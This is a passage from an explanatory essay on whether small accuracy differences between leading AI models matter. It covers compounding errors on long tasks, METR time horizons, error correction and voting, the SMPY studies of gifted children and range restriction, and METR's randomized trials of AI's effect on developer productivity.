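Toby Ord of Oxford University applied the same reasoning to METR's time-horizon data in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He measured tasks in minutes of human work instead of steps, and assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute. Its success rate then falls exponentially as tasks get longer, and its 50% time horizon is its half-life. An agent with a half-life of one hour completes half of one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks.

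Under this model, an agent reaches 80% success only on tasks about a third as long as its half-life, 90% at a seventh and 99% at a seventieth. Each further tenfold cut in the failure rate requires tasks about a tenth as long. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, the model predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR's estimate was 15 minutes, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents rarely recover from mistakes.

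Ord changed his mind in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after accepting a new analysis of METR's data in which every model's failure rate per minute fell as tasks got longer. If so, agents would do worse on short tasks than the half-life model predicts, and better on long ones. But two curves that fitted the data about equally well gave 99% horizons that differed by a factor of 20, so he called horizons at that level "deeply uncertain". The choice of curve matters less for ranking models. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) found that exponential and logistic curves gave closely matching rankings on a set of mathematical programming problems.

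*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the failure rate may appear to fall only because tasks differ in risk. Suppose half of all tasks carry a 5% risk of failure every ten minutes and the other half carry a 40% risk. Among ten-minute tasks, 22.5% fail. By 40 minutes, most attempts at the riskier tasks have failed, so extending the tasks from 40 to 50 minutes removes only about 10% of the remaining successes. The risk appears to have halved, although it never changed within any task. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his original essay.

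METR's repeated runs provide some information about how the failure rate changes during a task. Zhao found no evidence in them that it falls, and found signs that it rises for several leading models. However, this interpretation assumes that the first hour of a two-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task, which can't be checked with METR's data.

### Long tasks made of easy steps

Researchers can test the assumptions more directly by making every step easy. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to five-letter words. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge.

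Sinha and colleagues first tested open-weight models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, without letting them reason before answering. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first step. Even so, the best model's chance of having made no mistake fell below 50% within 15 turns. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that would have taken 69 turns.

One cause was that errors led to more errors. When the researchers replaced a model's earlier answers with a mixture of right and wrong ones, its accuracy at turn 100 fell as the share of wrong answers rose. Larger models handled a long, correct history well, but a history full of mistakes still made them less accurate. Models that reasoned before answering did not have this problem.

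The researchers also measured how many numbers leading models of 2025 could add in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. The third column below shows the accuracy per step, calculated from these lengths with the compounding formula.

| Model | Steps completed | Implied accuracy per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.990% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 99.948% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.81% |

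GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 differ by about 0.04 percentage points in accuracy per step, but fivefold in the length of task they can complete. A benchmark of single additions would need about 14,000 items to detect that difference in accuracy. The conversion between accuracy and length is only approximate, since a model can split a long sum into parts. Sinha and colleagues also caution that success on their task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work.

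Making a task longer can also make the same steps harder. Zhao gave Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, chains of simple calculations in which each result fed into the next. One version had 24 steps, and the other had the same 24 steps followed by 24 more. The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs (87%) of the short version but only 573 of 800 (72%) of the long one. If its error rate had stayed the same as in the short version, it would have got all 48 steps right in at least 76% of runs. Zhao's figures imply that it did so in at most 22%.

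Most of the extra errors came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. When Zhao gave the model the last 24 steps as a new task, starting from the correct intermediate result, the error rate returned to that of a short task. A second open-weight model also did worse on the same steps when the chain was longer, but both models are far weaker than the current leaders.

Some evidence on stronger models comes from *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition* (Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues, 2026). The paper selected GPQA Diamond questions that Claude Opus 5 had answered correctly in all three attempts, then put ten of them in one prompt. Opus 5's accuracy on each question fell by about 7 percentage points. If a model answers each of ten questions correctly 93% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all ten right only 48% of the time. In smaller open-weight models, Li and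 colleagues traced similar losses to shorter reasoning on each question. Opus 5's accuracy fell by only 0.9 points when each prompt had six questions that were not selected for past success.

*ExeWorldBench* (2026) tested newer models on writing code for 3D scenes in which one event must cause the next. GPT-6 Astra's score on 13-stage sequences was about a fifth of its score on short ones. Its score fell least when it ran in OpenAI's Codex programming tool, so the software around a model can also affect its reliability on long tasks.

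Other results show success falling more slowly than simple compounding predicts. In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), ten models averaged 76.3% success on short tasks and 50.5% on tasks about four times as long, where compounding predicts only 34% (0.763⁴). No single decay formula fits all ten models, however. Qwen3 30B did worse than compounding predicts from its short-task rate (22.2% instead of 33.0%), and the paper suggests that agents tend to persist in early mistakes. The three strongest models still succeeded at least 79% of the time on the longest tasks.

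### Noticing and repairing mistakes

An agent that checks its work can keep errors from compounding. If it makes a mistake on 1% of steps but catches and repairs 90% of its mistakes, only 0.1% of steps end in an error. Over 100 steps it succeeds about 90% of the time, as often as an agent that is 99.9% accurate and never checks. A benchmark that only scores a single answer as right or wrong may not measure how well agents correct their mistakes.

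The most extreme demonstration is *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025), which used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves disks between three pegs. With 20 disks, the puzzle takes 1,048,575 moves, so a model with a 1% error rate per move would almost certainly fail within the first thousand. Meyerson and colleagues had each model call choose just one move, and repeated the call until one answer was several votes ahead of every other. Their system completed the puzzle without error, using relatively small models.

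If the correct answer has probability p and competes with one wrong answer, it wins a vote that requires a lead of k with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ)

At 99% accuracy per vote, a lead of four votes gives about a 99% chance of completing the whole puzzle. At 99.9%, a lead of three is enough. A model that makes a tenth as many errors could complete tasks ten times as long without voting, but with voting it saves only about one call in four. When people can divide a task into small steps and use voting on each, a small difference in accuracy near 100% mostly affects how many calls the task takes.

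Most work is harder to divide than the Towers of Hanoi, whose steps and rules are known in advance. Voting also fails if a model usually makes the same mistake at a given step, because the wrong answer then wins.

### Failures that repeat

The benefit of retrying a whole task also depends on whether attempts are independent. If a model has an independent 50% chance of solving a task on each attempt, it will succeed at least once in ten attempts 99.9% of the time. If it always solves half of the tasks and never solves the others, its average success rate is also 50%, but ten attempts at each task solve no more tasks than one attempt.

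METR's data are closer to the second case. Nguyen and Fithian found that repeated attempts at a task usually all succeeded or all failed. Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in questions that models answered correctly when asked one at a time but missed when asked several at once. A given model tended to lose accuracy on the same questions however many were asked together (a correlation of 0.81), while different models tended to lose it on different questions (0.24). Passing a failed task to another model may therefore help more than asking the same model again.

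Agents can be less predictable on other tasks. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models five times on each task in two benchmarks, one of customer service and one of general assistance. Agents that solved a task in one run often failed it in another. METR's results may be more consistent between runs because its tasks range from seconds to many hours in length, so many are far too easy or far too hard for a given model.

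### Needing every success or only one

The value of a small gain depends on how many attempts have to succeed. Pass^k is the probability that all k attempts succeed, and pass@k is the probability that at least one does (*On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, 2026). The table gives both for 50 independent attempts.

| Success per attempt | All 50 succeed | At least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | almost 0% | 5% |
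| 1% | almost 0% | 39% |
| 97% | 22% | almost 100% |
| 98% | 36% | almost 100% |
| 99.9% | 95% | almost 100% |

A company that lets an agent issue refunds without supervision needs nearly all of them to be right, so the differences in the lower half of the table matter to it. Someone looking for a mathematical proof or a software flaw needs only one success. A rise in the success rate from 97% to 98% barely helps that person, but a rise from 0.1% to 1% makes success ten times as likely on each attempt. A saturated benchmark measures little of this kind of gain, because it occurs on problems that models almost always fail.

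Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent with a 90% success rate may be useful to someone who reviews its work, but unacceptable if it acts alone. Some industries demand much higher reliability. The US aviation regulator, for example, has a target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Across models released over 24 months, Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy. Their measure of reliability combined agents' consistency between runs, their tolerance of faults and rewording, and how well they judged their own chances of success. A higher benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that an agent can work unsupervised.

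Relying on one success among many attempts requires a cheap way to recognise it. A computer can check a formal proof, and a tester can run an attack on a copy of the software. If a person has to read every attempt, failures also cost money, and *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) argues that the cost per success should include failed attempts, recovery and review. If each attempt costs $2 to run and $20 to review, a model with a 1% success rate costs $2,200 per success on average.

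Retries also help less when a single attempt must get several parts right, a point that *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) makes formally. Suppose a problem has two parts and a model has a 50% chance of solving each. With two attempts at each part separately, it solves both 56% of the time. With two attempts at the whole problem, it succeeds only 44% of the time, because a correct first part in one attempt can't be combined with a correct second part in the other.

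For very long searches, accuracy per step matters even when one success is enough. Over 1,000 steps, if errors can't be repaired, ten attempts at 99% accuracy per step have a 0.04% chance of at least one success, while ten at 99.9% have a 99% chance. The safety official would therefore need to know how many steps a dangerous task takes, whether the model can check its progress, and how many attempts an attacker could make before someone noticed.

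### Why a benchmark score is not a step's error rate

A benchmark score is a success rate per item, not per step, so it can't be put directly into the compounding formula. The scores of models A and B therefore don't show that B, at 98%, is nearly three times as likely as A to complete a 100-step task. An item may contain dozens of steps, or be much harder than anything in the real task. A model also usually starts each item afresh, whereas in a long task it works with earlier results, some of them wrong.

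The kind of error matters as well. Suppose B's 2% of failures all come from one type of question that it always gets wrong. B would then complete every 100-step task that has no steps of that type and fail every one that has any. The formula's prediction of 13% would be wrong in both cases.

Faulty benchmark items make the calculation even less reliable. If 2% of the answer keys are wrong, B may have made no real mistakes and A only one per hundred items. At those rates, A would complete 100 steps without error 37% of the time, not the 5% calculated from its raw score, and B would do so every time, not 13% of the time.

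Measuring reliability on the long task itself avoids these problems. Zhao recommends that benchmarks which already repeat runs also record whether each run is still correct at fixed checkpoints, and that they include short and long tasks with the same opening steps. Testers could then see whether steps become harder as tasks grow longer, which a single pass or fail at the end can't show.

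## Long-term studies of gifted people: do differences within the top 1% predict achievement?

Psychologists have studied a human version of the question about models A and B for half a century. They ask whether, among children who all score near the top of an ordinary test, the more able ones achieve more as adults. Most of the evidence comes from one American project, the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth (SMPY), which has followed thousands of very able children into middle age. Its researchers found that differences within the top 1% do predict achievement. They could detect this only because they gave the children a test hard enough to distinguish between them, then waited decades to compare them on achievements rare enough that only some of the group reached them.

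### Giving children a test for older students

A school test for twelve-year-olds consists mostly of questions that an average twelve-year-old has a fair chance of answering. A child just inside the top 1% and a child in the top 0.01% will both get nearly all of them right, even though their abilities may be very different. Lubinski and Benbow (2021), in *Intellectual Precocity*, report that more than a third of the whole range of ability lies within the top 1%, because a few people are far above the rest.

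IQ tests also have ceilings. *A genome-wide analysis of putative functional and exonic variation* (Spain, Pedroso and colleagues, 2015) used data from a shortened IQ test that could not measure scores above about 150.

The remedy is above-level testing, in which children take a test made for older students. Julian Stanley, the Johns Hopkins University psychologist who founded SMPY, did this through talent searches. He invited seventh- and eighth-graders who had scored in the top few percent on their schools' routine tests to take the SAT, a college entrance exam for 17- and 18-year-olds. The spread of their scores was similar to that of students about to leave high school. Each half of the SAT has a maximum score of 800, and the cut-offs for children under 13 were as follows.

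| Level for age | SAT mathematics | SAT verbal |
|---|---|---|
| Average participant in a talent search | 430 | 370 |
| Top 1 in 200 | 500 | 430 |
| Top 1 in 10,000 | 700 | 630 |

A school test would have given all three levels much the same result, but SAT scores differ by about 200 points between the second and third levels. Lubinski and Benbow point out that nearly all of these children would have reached the ceiling if they had waited until 17 or 18 to take such tests.

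Something similar happened when members of the ablest group applied to graduate school. *Top 1 in 10,000* (Lubinski, Webb and colleagues, 2001) reports 125 participants' scores on the quantitative part of the GRE, the usual entrance exam. Of these participants, 86 (69%) got the maximum score, which fewer than 2% of all test-takers would normally get. Someone who saw only the GRE results might have concluded that the 86 were equally good at mathematics.

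A harder test ranks people better, but it does not guarantee that equal gaps in score represent equal gaps in ability. Lubinski and colleagues converted the SAT scores of their 320 participants into estimated IQs and got an average of 186. If IQ follows a normal distribution, fewer than one person in 20 million scores that high, yet the researchers had chosen these children for being about 1 in 10,000 in mathematical or verbal reasoning. The conversion exaggerates the differences between children because it treats a standard deviation among talent-search participants as equal to a standard deviation in the whole population, even though those participants came from roughly the top 3%, where people differ less.

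### The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth

Stanley started SMPY in 1971 and planned it to last fifty years. Lubinski and Benbow now run it from Vanderbilt University. The study's five cohorts include more than 6,000 people. The two earliest, from the 1970s, consist of children in the top 1% in mathematical reasoning. Members of the most able cohort, from 1980 to 1983, had to score at least 700 in mathematics or 630 in verbal reasoning before turning 13. The researchers also recruited 714 doctoral students in 1992 from leading US programmes in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM).

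The researchers contact participants again at intervals, for example at about ages 18, 23, 33 and 48 for one group. They ask about education, work and family, and collect records of publications and patents. When they wrote to the most able cohort at age 23, 80% of the men and 93% of the women replied. By 2016, researchers had published more than 400 papers using the data, according to *Nature* (2016).

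Stanley wanted to help the children as well as study them. According to *Nature*, his motto for graduate students was "no more dry bones methodology". Children who scored above the average for high-school seniors were invited to residential summer courses. A high score at twelve therefore measured ability and also led to opportunities that may have contributed to later success.

### Comparing quarters of the top 1%

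Wai, Lubinski and Benbow (2005) divided 1,975 people in the top 1% into quarters by their SAT scores at age 13, then compared the quarters' doctorates, patents, incomes and tenure at leading universities at about age 33. The higher-scoring participants had achieved more.

Lubinski and Benbow's review makes a similar comparison for over 2,300 people, more than 25 years after they took the SAT. It counts outcomes that are rare in the general population: doctorates (under 2% of people), patents (about 1%), refereed articles in STEM fields (under 1%), refereed literary publications, and incomes in the top 5%, which few people reach by their mid-thirties. The bottom quarter of the group did far better than the general population on these outcomes, and the top quarter did better still.

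In *Beyond the threshold hypothesis*, Robertson, Smeets and colleagues (2010) extended the argument to STEM graduate students. They found that even in this select group, cognitive ability mattered for careers, along with interests and preferences about how to live. Stewart-Williams reproduces their chart in *The IQ threshold hypothesis*. It shows achievement continuing to rise with ability within the top 1% in mathematics.

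Park, Lubinski and Benbow (2008) tested whether ability matters only because it gets people into universities with good teachers, equipment and contacts. In *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity*, they studied 1,586 people in the top 1%, grouped by whether their highest degree was a bachelor's, a master's or a doctorate. Within each group, people with higher SAT mathematics scores at 13 were more likely to have at least one patent or scientific publication. The highest scorers were also the most productive when the researchers looked only at people with graduate degrees from the top 15 STEM programmes (Association for Psychological Science, *It All Adds Up*).

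This comparison may even understate the effect of ability. Someone who earned a doctorate despite a lower score may have been unusually persistent, which also helps scientists publish. But people with the same degree can still differ in family wealth or the quality of early schooling, so the study does not prove that ability caused the whole difference.

### The top 1 in 10,000

Comparing the top 0.01% with the top 1% covers a wider range of ability. In the follow-up by Lubinski and colleagues, 56% of the top 0.01% group were pursuing or had earned a doctorate at age 23, compared with 25% of an earlier top-1% sample and about 1% of the general population. Of those pursuing doctorates, 42% were at a top-ten US university, twice the proportion in the top-1% sample.

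The first of these comparisons was between one group's plans and another group's completed degrees. In *Who rises to the top?*, Kell, Lubinski and Benbow (2013) followed up the same 320 people fifteen years later, at age 38, when 44% had a doctorate. That is about 1.8 times the rate in the top-1% sample, somewhat less than the "over twice" that the plans had suggested.

SMPY's results might have reflected something special about its participants or their summer courses. *When lightning strikes twice* (Makel, Kell and colleagues, 2016) therefore examined 259 equally able people at about age 40, drawn from a separate talent search at Duke University. *Life paths and accomplishments of mathematically precocious males and females four decades later* (Lubinski, Benbow and Kell, 2014) provides a comparison group of 1,650 people from SMPY's two top-1% cohorts, at about age 50.

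| Achievement | Top 1% | Top 0.01%, SMPY | Top 0.01%, Duke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorate | 25% | 44% | 37% |
| Tenure at a research university | 4.1% | 7.5% | 4.3% |
| At least one patent | – | 15% | 9% |
| At least one refereed publication | – | 24% | 39% |
| At least one book | – | 3% | 2% |
| Grant from the National Science Foundation | – | 6% | 4% |

The doctorate figures support an advantage for the top 0.01% in both talent searches. The tenure figures are less clear, because the Duke participants had almost the same rate as the top 1%, and 4.3% of 259 people is only about 11 professors. The Duke participants were also about ten years younger, so more of them may have received tenure later. The definitions of a research university may also differ slightly.

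Proportions are more informative here than totals because a few people can account for much of a total. The 1,650 people in the top 1% had 681 patents between them. One Duke participant held 43 patents.

In a study of 677 SMPY participants that Lubinski and Benbow cite, 12% had reached eminence in their careers by age 50. This is a high rate for such a demanding standard, but most participants did not meet it. A score at 13 predicts a group's success rate much better than it predicts whether a particular person will succeed.

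### What the pattern of abilities predicts

Among people in the top 1%, those with higher total SAT scores tended to have more creative achievements of all kinds, and the balance between their mathematics and verbal scores helped to predict whether they produced literary work or science and technology. Park (2007), in *Contrasting intellectual patterns predict creativity in the arts and sciences*, tracked 2,409 such people for more than 25 years. He called the sum of the two scores the level, and the mathematics score minus the verbal score the tilt. Someone with 600 in mathematics and 450 in verbal has a level of 1,050 and a tilt of +150, and swapping the two scores would change only the tilt, to −150.

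The same difference appeared among the top 1 in 10,000. Lubinski and colleagues divided their participants into those much better at mathematics, those much better at verbal reasoning and those with balanced scores. About 69% of the mathematical group studied mathematics, engineering or the physical sciences as undergraduates, compared with 29% of the verbal group. For the humanities and arts, the figures were 8% and 42%. The balanced group fell between the other two in both sets of subjects.

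A third ability, spatial reasoning, improved these predictions. In the late 1970s, 563 SMPY participants took spatial reasoning tests. By age 48, 160 of them had a patent or a refereed publication. Lubinski and Benbow report that mathematical and verbal scores accounted for 10.5% of the variation in which kind of creative work they had produced, and spatial scores for a further 7.5%. The other 82% was unexplained, though the participants had taken the tests 35 years earlier.

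A test can miss exceptional people because it measures the wrong ability, even if it is hard enough to distinguish among top scorers. In the 1920s, the psychologist Lewis Terman used a largely verbal IQ test to choose children for a study of giftedness. Two boys who missed the cut-off, Luis Alvarez and William Shockley, later won Nobel Prizes in physics. Lubinski and colleagues think a test of mathematical reasoning would probably have identified both.

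### Why correlations shrink at the top

Within the top 1%, the correlation between ability and achievement is usually weak, partly because the range of ability is narrow. A correlation measures how much of the variation in one quantity goes with variation in another, so when everybody in a study has similar ability, other influences such as luck, health and ambition account for more of the differences in achievement. Statisticians call this effect range restriction.

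Suppose ability has a correlation of 0.50 with some measure of achievement across the whole population, both follow a normal distribution, and the relationship is a straight line. Let u be the standard deviation of ability in the group under study, divided by its standard deviation in the whole population. If r is the correlation in the whole population, the correlation within the group is

r × u / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

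Within the top 1%, u is about 0.31, so the correlation falls from 0.50 to 0.18. The table's last column shows roughly how many people a study needs for an 80% chance of detecting the correlation at the conventional 95% confidence level.

| Group studied | Spread of ability, u | Correlation | People needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole population | 1.00 | 0.50 | 30 |
| Top 10% | 0.41 | 0.23 | 145 |
| Top 1% | 0.31 | 0.18 | 250 |
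| Top 0.01% | 0.23 | 0.13 | 460 |

In every row, an extra standard deviation of ability raises expected achievement by half a standard deviation, whether the person starts at the average or in the top 1%. The lower correlations come entirely from the smaller spread of ability.

Even a correlation of 0.18, which most readers would call weak, can double or nearly triple the chance of exceptional achievement. Under the same assumptions, about 9% of people in the bottom quarter of the top 1% in ability would also reach the top 1% in achievement, compared with 19% of those in the top quarter. About 1.4% of the bottom quarter would reach the top 0.1% in achievement, compared with 4% of the top quarter.

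Range restriction does not prove that ability keeps mattering at the top. If ability stopped mattering there, the correlation within the top 1% would be zero, and a small study could easily have too few people to distinguish zero from 0.18. SMPY's comparisons between quarters are better evidence because the samples are large and the comparisons show directly whether success becomes more common as ability rises.

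### The threshold hypothesis

Many people have believed that more intelligence helps up to a certain level and makes little or no difference above it. This idea is called the threshold hypothesis, and Stewart-Williams says writers most often put the threshold at an IQ of 120. Wai and Brown (2021), in *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise*, note that researchers often trace the idea to the psychologist J. P. Guilford. In a stronger version, very high intelligence gets in the way of creativity.

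Some studies support a threshold above which higher intelligence stops helping, but mostly for creative potential and not for actual achievements. Researchers measure creative potential with tasks such as listing unusual uses for a can. The brain-imaging study *Gray matter correlates of creative potential* cites evidence that intelligence contributes to this potential only up to an above-average IQ. On this view, above-average intelligence is necessary for creativity but not sufficient.

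Wai and Brown reply that several of the supporting studies had small samples, and that the ones reporting a threshold placed it at different levels. Several larger studies and reviews found no threshold, and Guilford himself failed to find support for one. Range restriction weakens a real correlation among people above an IQ of 120, so a study with 30 such people has little chance of detecting it, and researchers may mistake the result for a plateau.

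Lubinski and Benbow set out four requirements for a fair test: an ability measure that can distinguish among the ablest people, a large sample, several kinds of achievement with high ceilings or low base rates, and enough years for people to develop expertise. A bachelor's degree, for example, has too low a ceiling. In the ablest SMPY cohort, 93% already had one at age 23, so a study that used the degree as its only measure of success would have found almost no difference for ability to explain.

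Those requirements apply to studies of the very top, but the threshold hypothesis can also be tested in the general population. Brown, Wai and Chabris (2021) did this in *Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?*, using data on 48,558 people from four representative long-term studies in the United States and Britain. Ability in youth was positively associated with most later outcomes in education, work and health, and most of the relationships were close to straight lines. Departures from a straight line were tiny or did not recur across the datasets, and the researchers found no point above which higher scores stopped helping.

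This is strong evidence against a threshold at IQ 120, which about one person in eleven exceeds. It is less informative about the top 0.1%, because a sample of 48,558 contains only about 50 such people and ordinary tests may not separate them. The evidence for that range still comes mainly from the talent searches.

### Top earners and early stars

In *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023) linked 59,000 Swedish men's incomes to their scores on a compulsory military test. Average cognitive ability rose steeply with income up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at about one standard deviation above the mean. Men in the top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than those just below them.

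Range restriction cannot explain this result. If the relationship were linear with a correlation of 0.50, the top 1% of earners would have an average ability about 1.3 standard deviations above the mean, well above that of people earning slightly less. Very high incomes must depend largely on something else, such as family background, choice of industry or luck. Swedish enlistment results also usually come on a nine-point scale whose top category contains about 4% of men, which would hide differences among the ablest.

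The Swedish researchers examined the ability of successful people, whereas SMPY follows able people to see how successful they become. These approaches can give different answers. If inheritance and luck put many people of moderate ability in the top 1% of earners, the group's average ability will be moderate, even though exceptionally able people are more likely than moderately able people to join it. The Swedish result is therefore strong evidence against inferring great ability from a very high income, but weaker evidence that income stops rising with ability.

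Güllich, Barth and colleagues (2025) reviewed evidence on 34,839 adult top performers, including Nobel laureates, Olympic medallists, leading chess players and composers, in *Science*. In several fields, nearly 90% of top young performers and top adult performers were different people. Adults who reached the highest level had often progressed more slowly when young and had practised a wider range of activities.

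Early success can predict adult success even if 90% of top adult performers were not early stars. Suppose 1% of children in some field are early stars, and each is ten times as likely as any other child to become a top adult performer. About 91% of the top adults would still come from the other children, because they outnumber the early stars 99 to 1.

The review also found that, among top adult performers, those who reached the very highest level had tended to perform less well when young. This is harder to attribute to range restriction, which can shrink a positive correlation towards zero but can't make it negative. One possible reason for the pattern is that intensive early practice in a single discipline brings quick results but leaves less room to develop later.

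SMPY's findings are compatible with this because the SAT at age 12 measures something different from a junior chess title. Most of the children had not yet taken the courses that the SAT assumes, so a high score depended largely on reasoning. A junior title depends much more on years of practice in one game. The two bodies of evidence therefore conflict less than they seem to, and part of the conflict is about how much early performance reflects ability and how much it reflects training.

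### Schooling, interests and selection

Schooling could account for part of SMPY's results. In the most able cohort, 95% had some form of acceleration, such as skipping a grade or taking college courses early. Lubinski and colleagues acknowledge that a control group without these opportunities might not have done as well. In two later 25-year studies, participants who had more acceleration went on to produce more creative work, including STEM publications, than intellectual peers who had less. Neither study assigned acceleration at random, so the more ambitious children may have sought it out.

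If higher scorers also received more acceleration, some of the apparent effect of ability is due to teaching. The SAT would still predict achievement just as well, but a child with the same score and no access to advanced courses might achieve less.

Interests and effort matter too. Early in graduate school, the STEM students who became leaders in their fields by age 50 had reported more interest in science and less interest in other subjects than their peers, and they devoted more time to their careers. In SMPY's surveys, people in their mid-thirties differed widely in how many hours they were willing to work, even in an ideal job. These differences help explain why people with the same score achieve such different amounts.

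Participants in talent searches are also a selected group, because somebody had to notice them and their families had to accept an invitation to a college entrance exam. *Improving Gifted Talent Development Can Help Solve Multiple Consequential Real-World Problems* reports that the findings within the top 1% also hold in random samples of gifted people. Recruitment therefore probably didn't create the whole pattern, though it may have affected the pattern's size.

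### What carries over to AI models

To compare top AI models, as with gifted children, both the test and the outcome must be hard enough to separate them. If the buyer at the insurance company compares A and B on short, routine claims that both handle correctly, she will find no difference in usefulness, for the same reason that a bachelor's degree did not distinguish SMPY's participants.

Range restriction affects comparisons of leading models too. Suppose a benchmark has a correlation of 0.90 with usefulness across all models. If the leaders' abilities have only a tenth of the overall spread, the correlation among them falls to about 0.20. Finding little connection between score and usefulness among the top few models therefore doesn't show that the benchmark is useless, though it may not predict which of them is better.

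The effect sizes in SMPY do not carry over to AI models. Each quarter of SMPY's top 1% contained hundreds of people, while there are only a handful of leading models. With five models, a correlation has to exceed 0.88 to be statistically significant. Adding versions from the same developers helps less than it seems to, because related models are not independent cases.

Developers can also tune a model to a well-known benchmark more thoroughly than most twelve-year-olds could prepare for the SAT. Like a junior chess title, the resulting score partly reflects training for one specific task, so it could predict later performance much less well than SAT scores at age 12 did in SMPY.

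Researchers also have less time to study an AI model than a person. SMPY's researchers waited 25 years or more for patents and publications to accumulate, but Anthropic replaced Claude Fable 5 with Fable 5.2 after five months. Studies of AI models therefore have to use outcomes that appear within weeks. Those outcomes are usually less demanding, and top models differ least on them.

The results for people also partly reflect competition. Universities have a limited number of tenured posts, so a slightly stronger candidate can get the post while a nearly equal one gets nothing. A small difference in ability then produces a larger difference in careers than in the work itself. Something similar may happen with AI models if most customers choose the one at the top of a leaderboard, but customers can also use several models or keep an older one that meets their needs.

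One person has one career, whereas a company can run millions of copies of the same model. If model B makes one fewer error than model A in every thousand tasks, nobody in a single office would notice, but over ten million tasks B makes 10,000 fewer errors. Copying also multiplies flaws, because copies of one model are likely to repeat each other's mistakes, while a group of 320 gifted people will approach a problem in many ways and make different mistakes. A small difference between two models could therefore have much larger effects than a small difference between two people, and SMPY's data can't be used to estimate how much larger.

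The studies of gifted people mainly measure doctorates, patents, publications and other achievements that society rewards. They provide no evidence on whether slightly greater ability makes a person, let alone an AI model, more dangerous.

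## Trials and graded work: do higher-scoring models do more useful work?

Researchers can assign AI models to workers at random, giving some workers one model and others a different one or none. The groups should then differ on average only in the model, so a difference in their work that is too large for chance is the model's effect. Studies of gifted people never fully separate ability from schooling and ambition, because nobody can assign mathematical talent to children at random. A cheaper way to test a model is to have it do a job alone and ask someone who knows the job to judge the result.

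### A trial in which AI slowed programmers down

METR ran the best-known trial between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 tasks they wanted to do anyway on open-source projects they knew well. METR paid them $150 an hour and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. On average, tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards still believed it had saved them about 20%.

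METR (2026) later noted that the leading models of that time could solve 40% to 52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified without help. A model could therefore solve about half the problems in a programming benchmark and still make skilled programmers slower. These developers knew their own code unusually well, which left less for the AI to contribute, and they had to read and correct its output.

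The trial compared AI with no AI, so it can't show whether a higher-scoring model would have done better. But it casts doubt on the common practice of comparing models by asking users. People who mistake a 19% loss for a 20% gain are unlikely to notice a difference of a few per cent between two models.

### Why METR could not repeat it

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer AI tools. Ten developers from the first trial and 47 new developers submitted more than 800 tasks. METR published the results in February 2026 and described them as an unreliable guide to AI's effect (METR, 2026).

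| Group | Change in task time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, original developers | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Late 2025, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Late 2025, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both later intervals are consistent with no effect. In *METR's developer productivity research*, Bowley (2026) objected to posts that presented the 18% as proof of a productivity boost.

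The main problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk doing unaided. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made people choosier.

Withholding a few tasks from a trial can remove most of the measured benefit of AI. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. With AI, eight take nine and a half hours each and two take one hour each, so the total falls from 100 hours to 78. If the developer withholds the two tasks that AI speeds up most, the measured saving will be 5% instead of 22%.

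A reanalysis by TFD (2026), *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, supports the direction of this bias. It estimated a 6% speed-up across all tasks and 12% on those that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. If the withheld tasks were like these, including them would have raised the average, though perhaps not to the very large gains that some developers reported.

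Timing the work had also become difficult. Developers who ran several AI agents at once worked on other tasks while they waited, so the hours they recorded for one task no longer measured how much of their time it took. One developer didn't finish any of the tasks they were assigned to do without AI.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) nonetheless concluded that newer models probably speed developers up, unlike the models of early 2025. The returning developers' results moved in that direction. The change from 19% longer to 18% shorter is about 2.3 standard errors if we treat the two estimates as independent. But better models are only one possible cause. The developers had more practice with AI by then, the tools around the models had improved, and the ten who returned may not have been typical of the original group.

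### Comparing one model with another

A trial avoids the refusals if every participant gets AI and only the model varies. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot of this design. METR randomly assigned participants to Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, or Claude Fable 5, released in June. Each had eight hours of active working time for the same task, which was to make a script for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) run faster.

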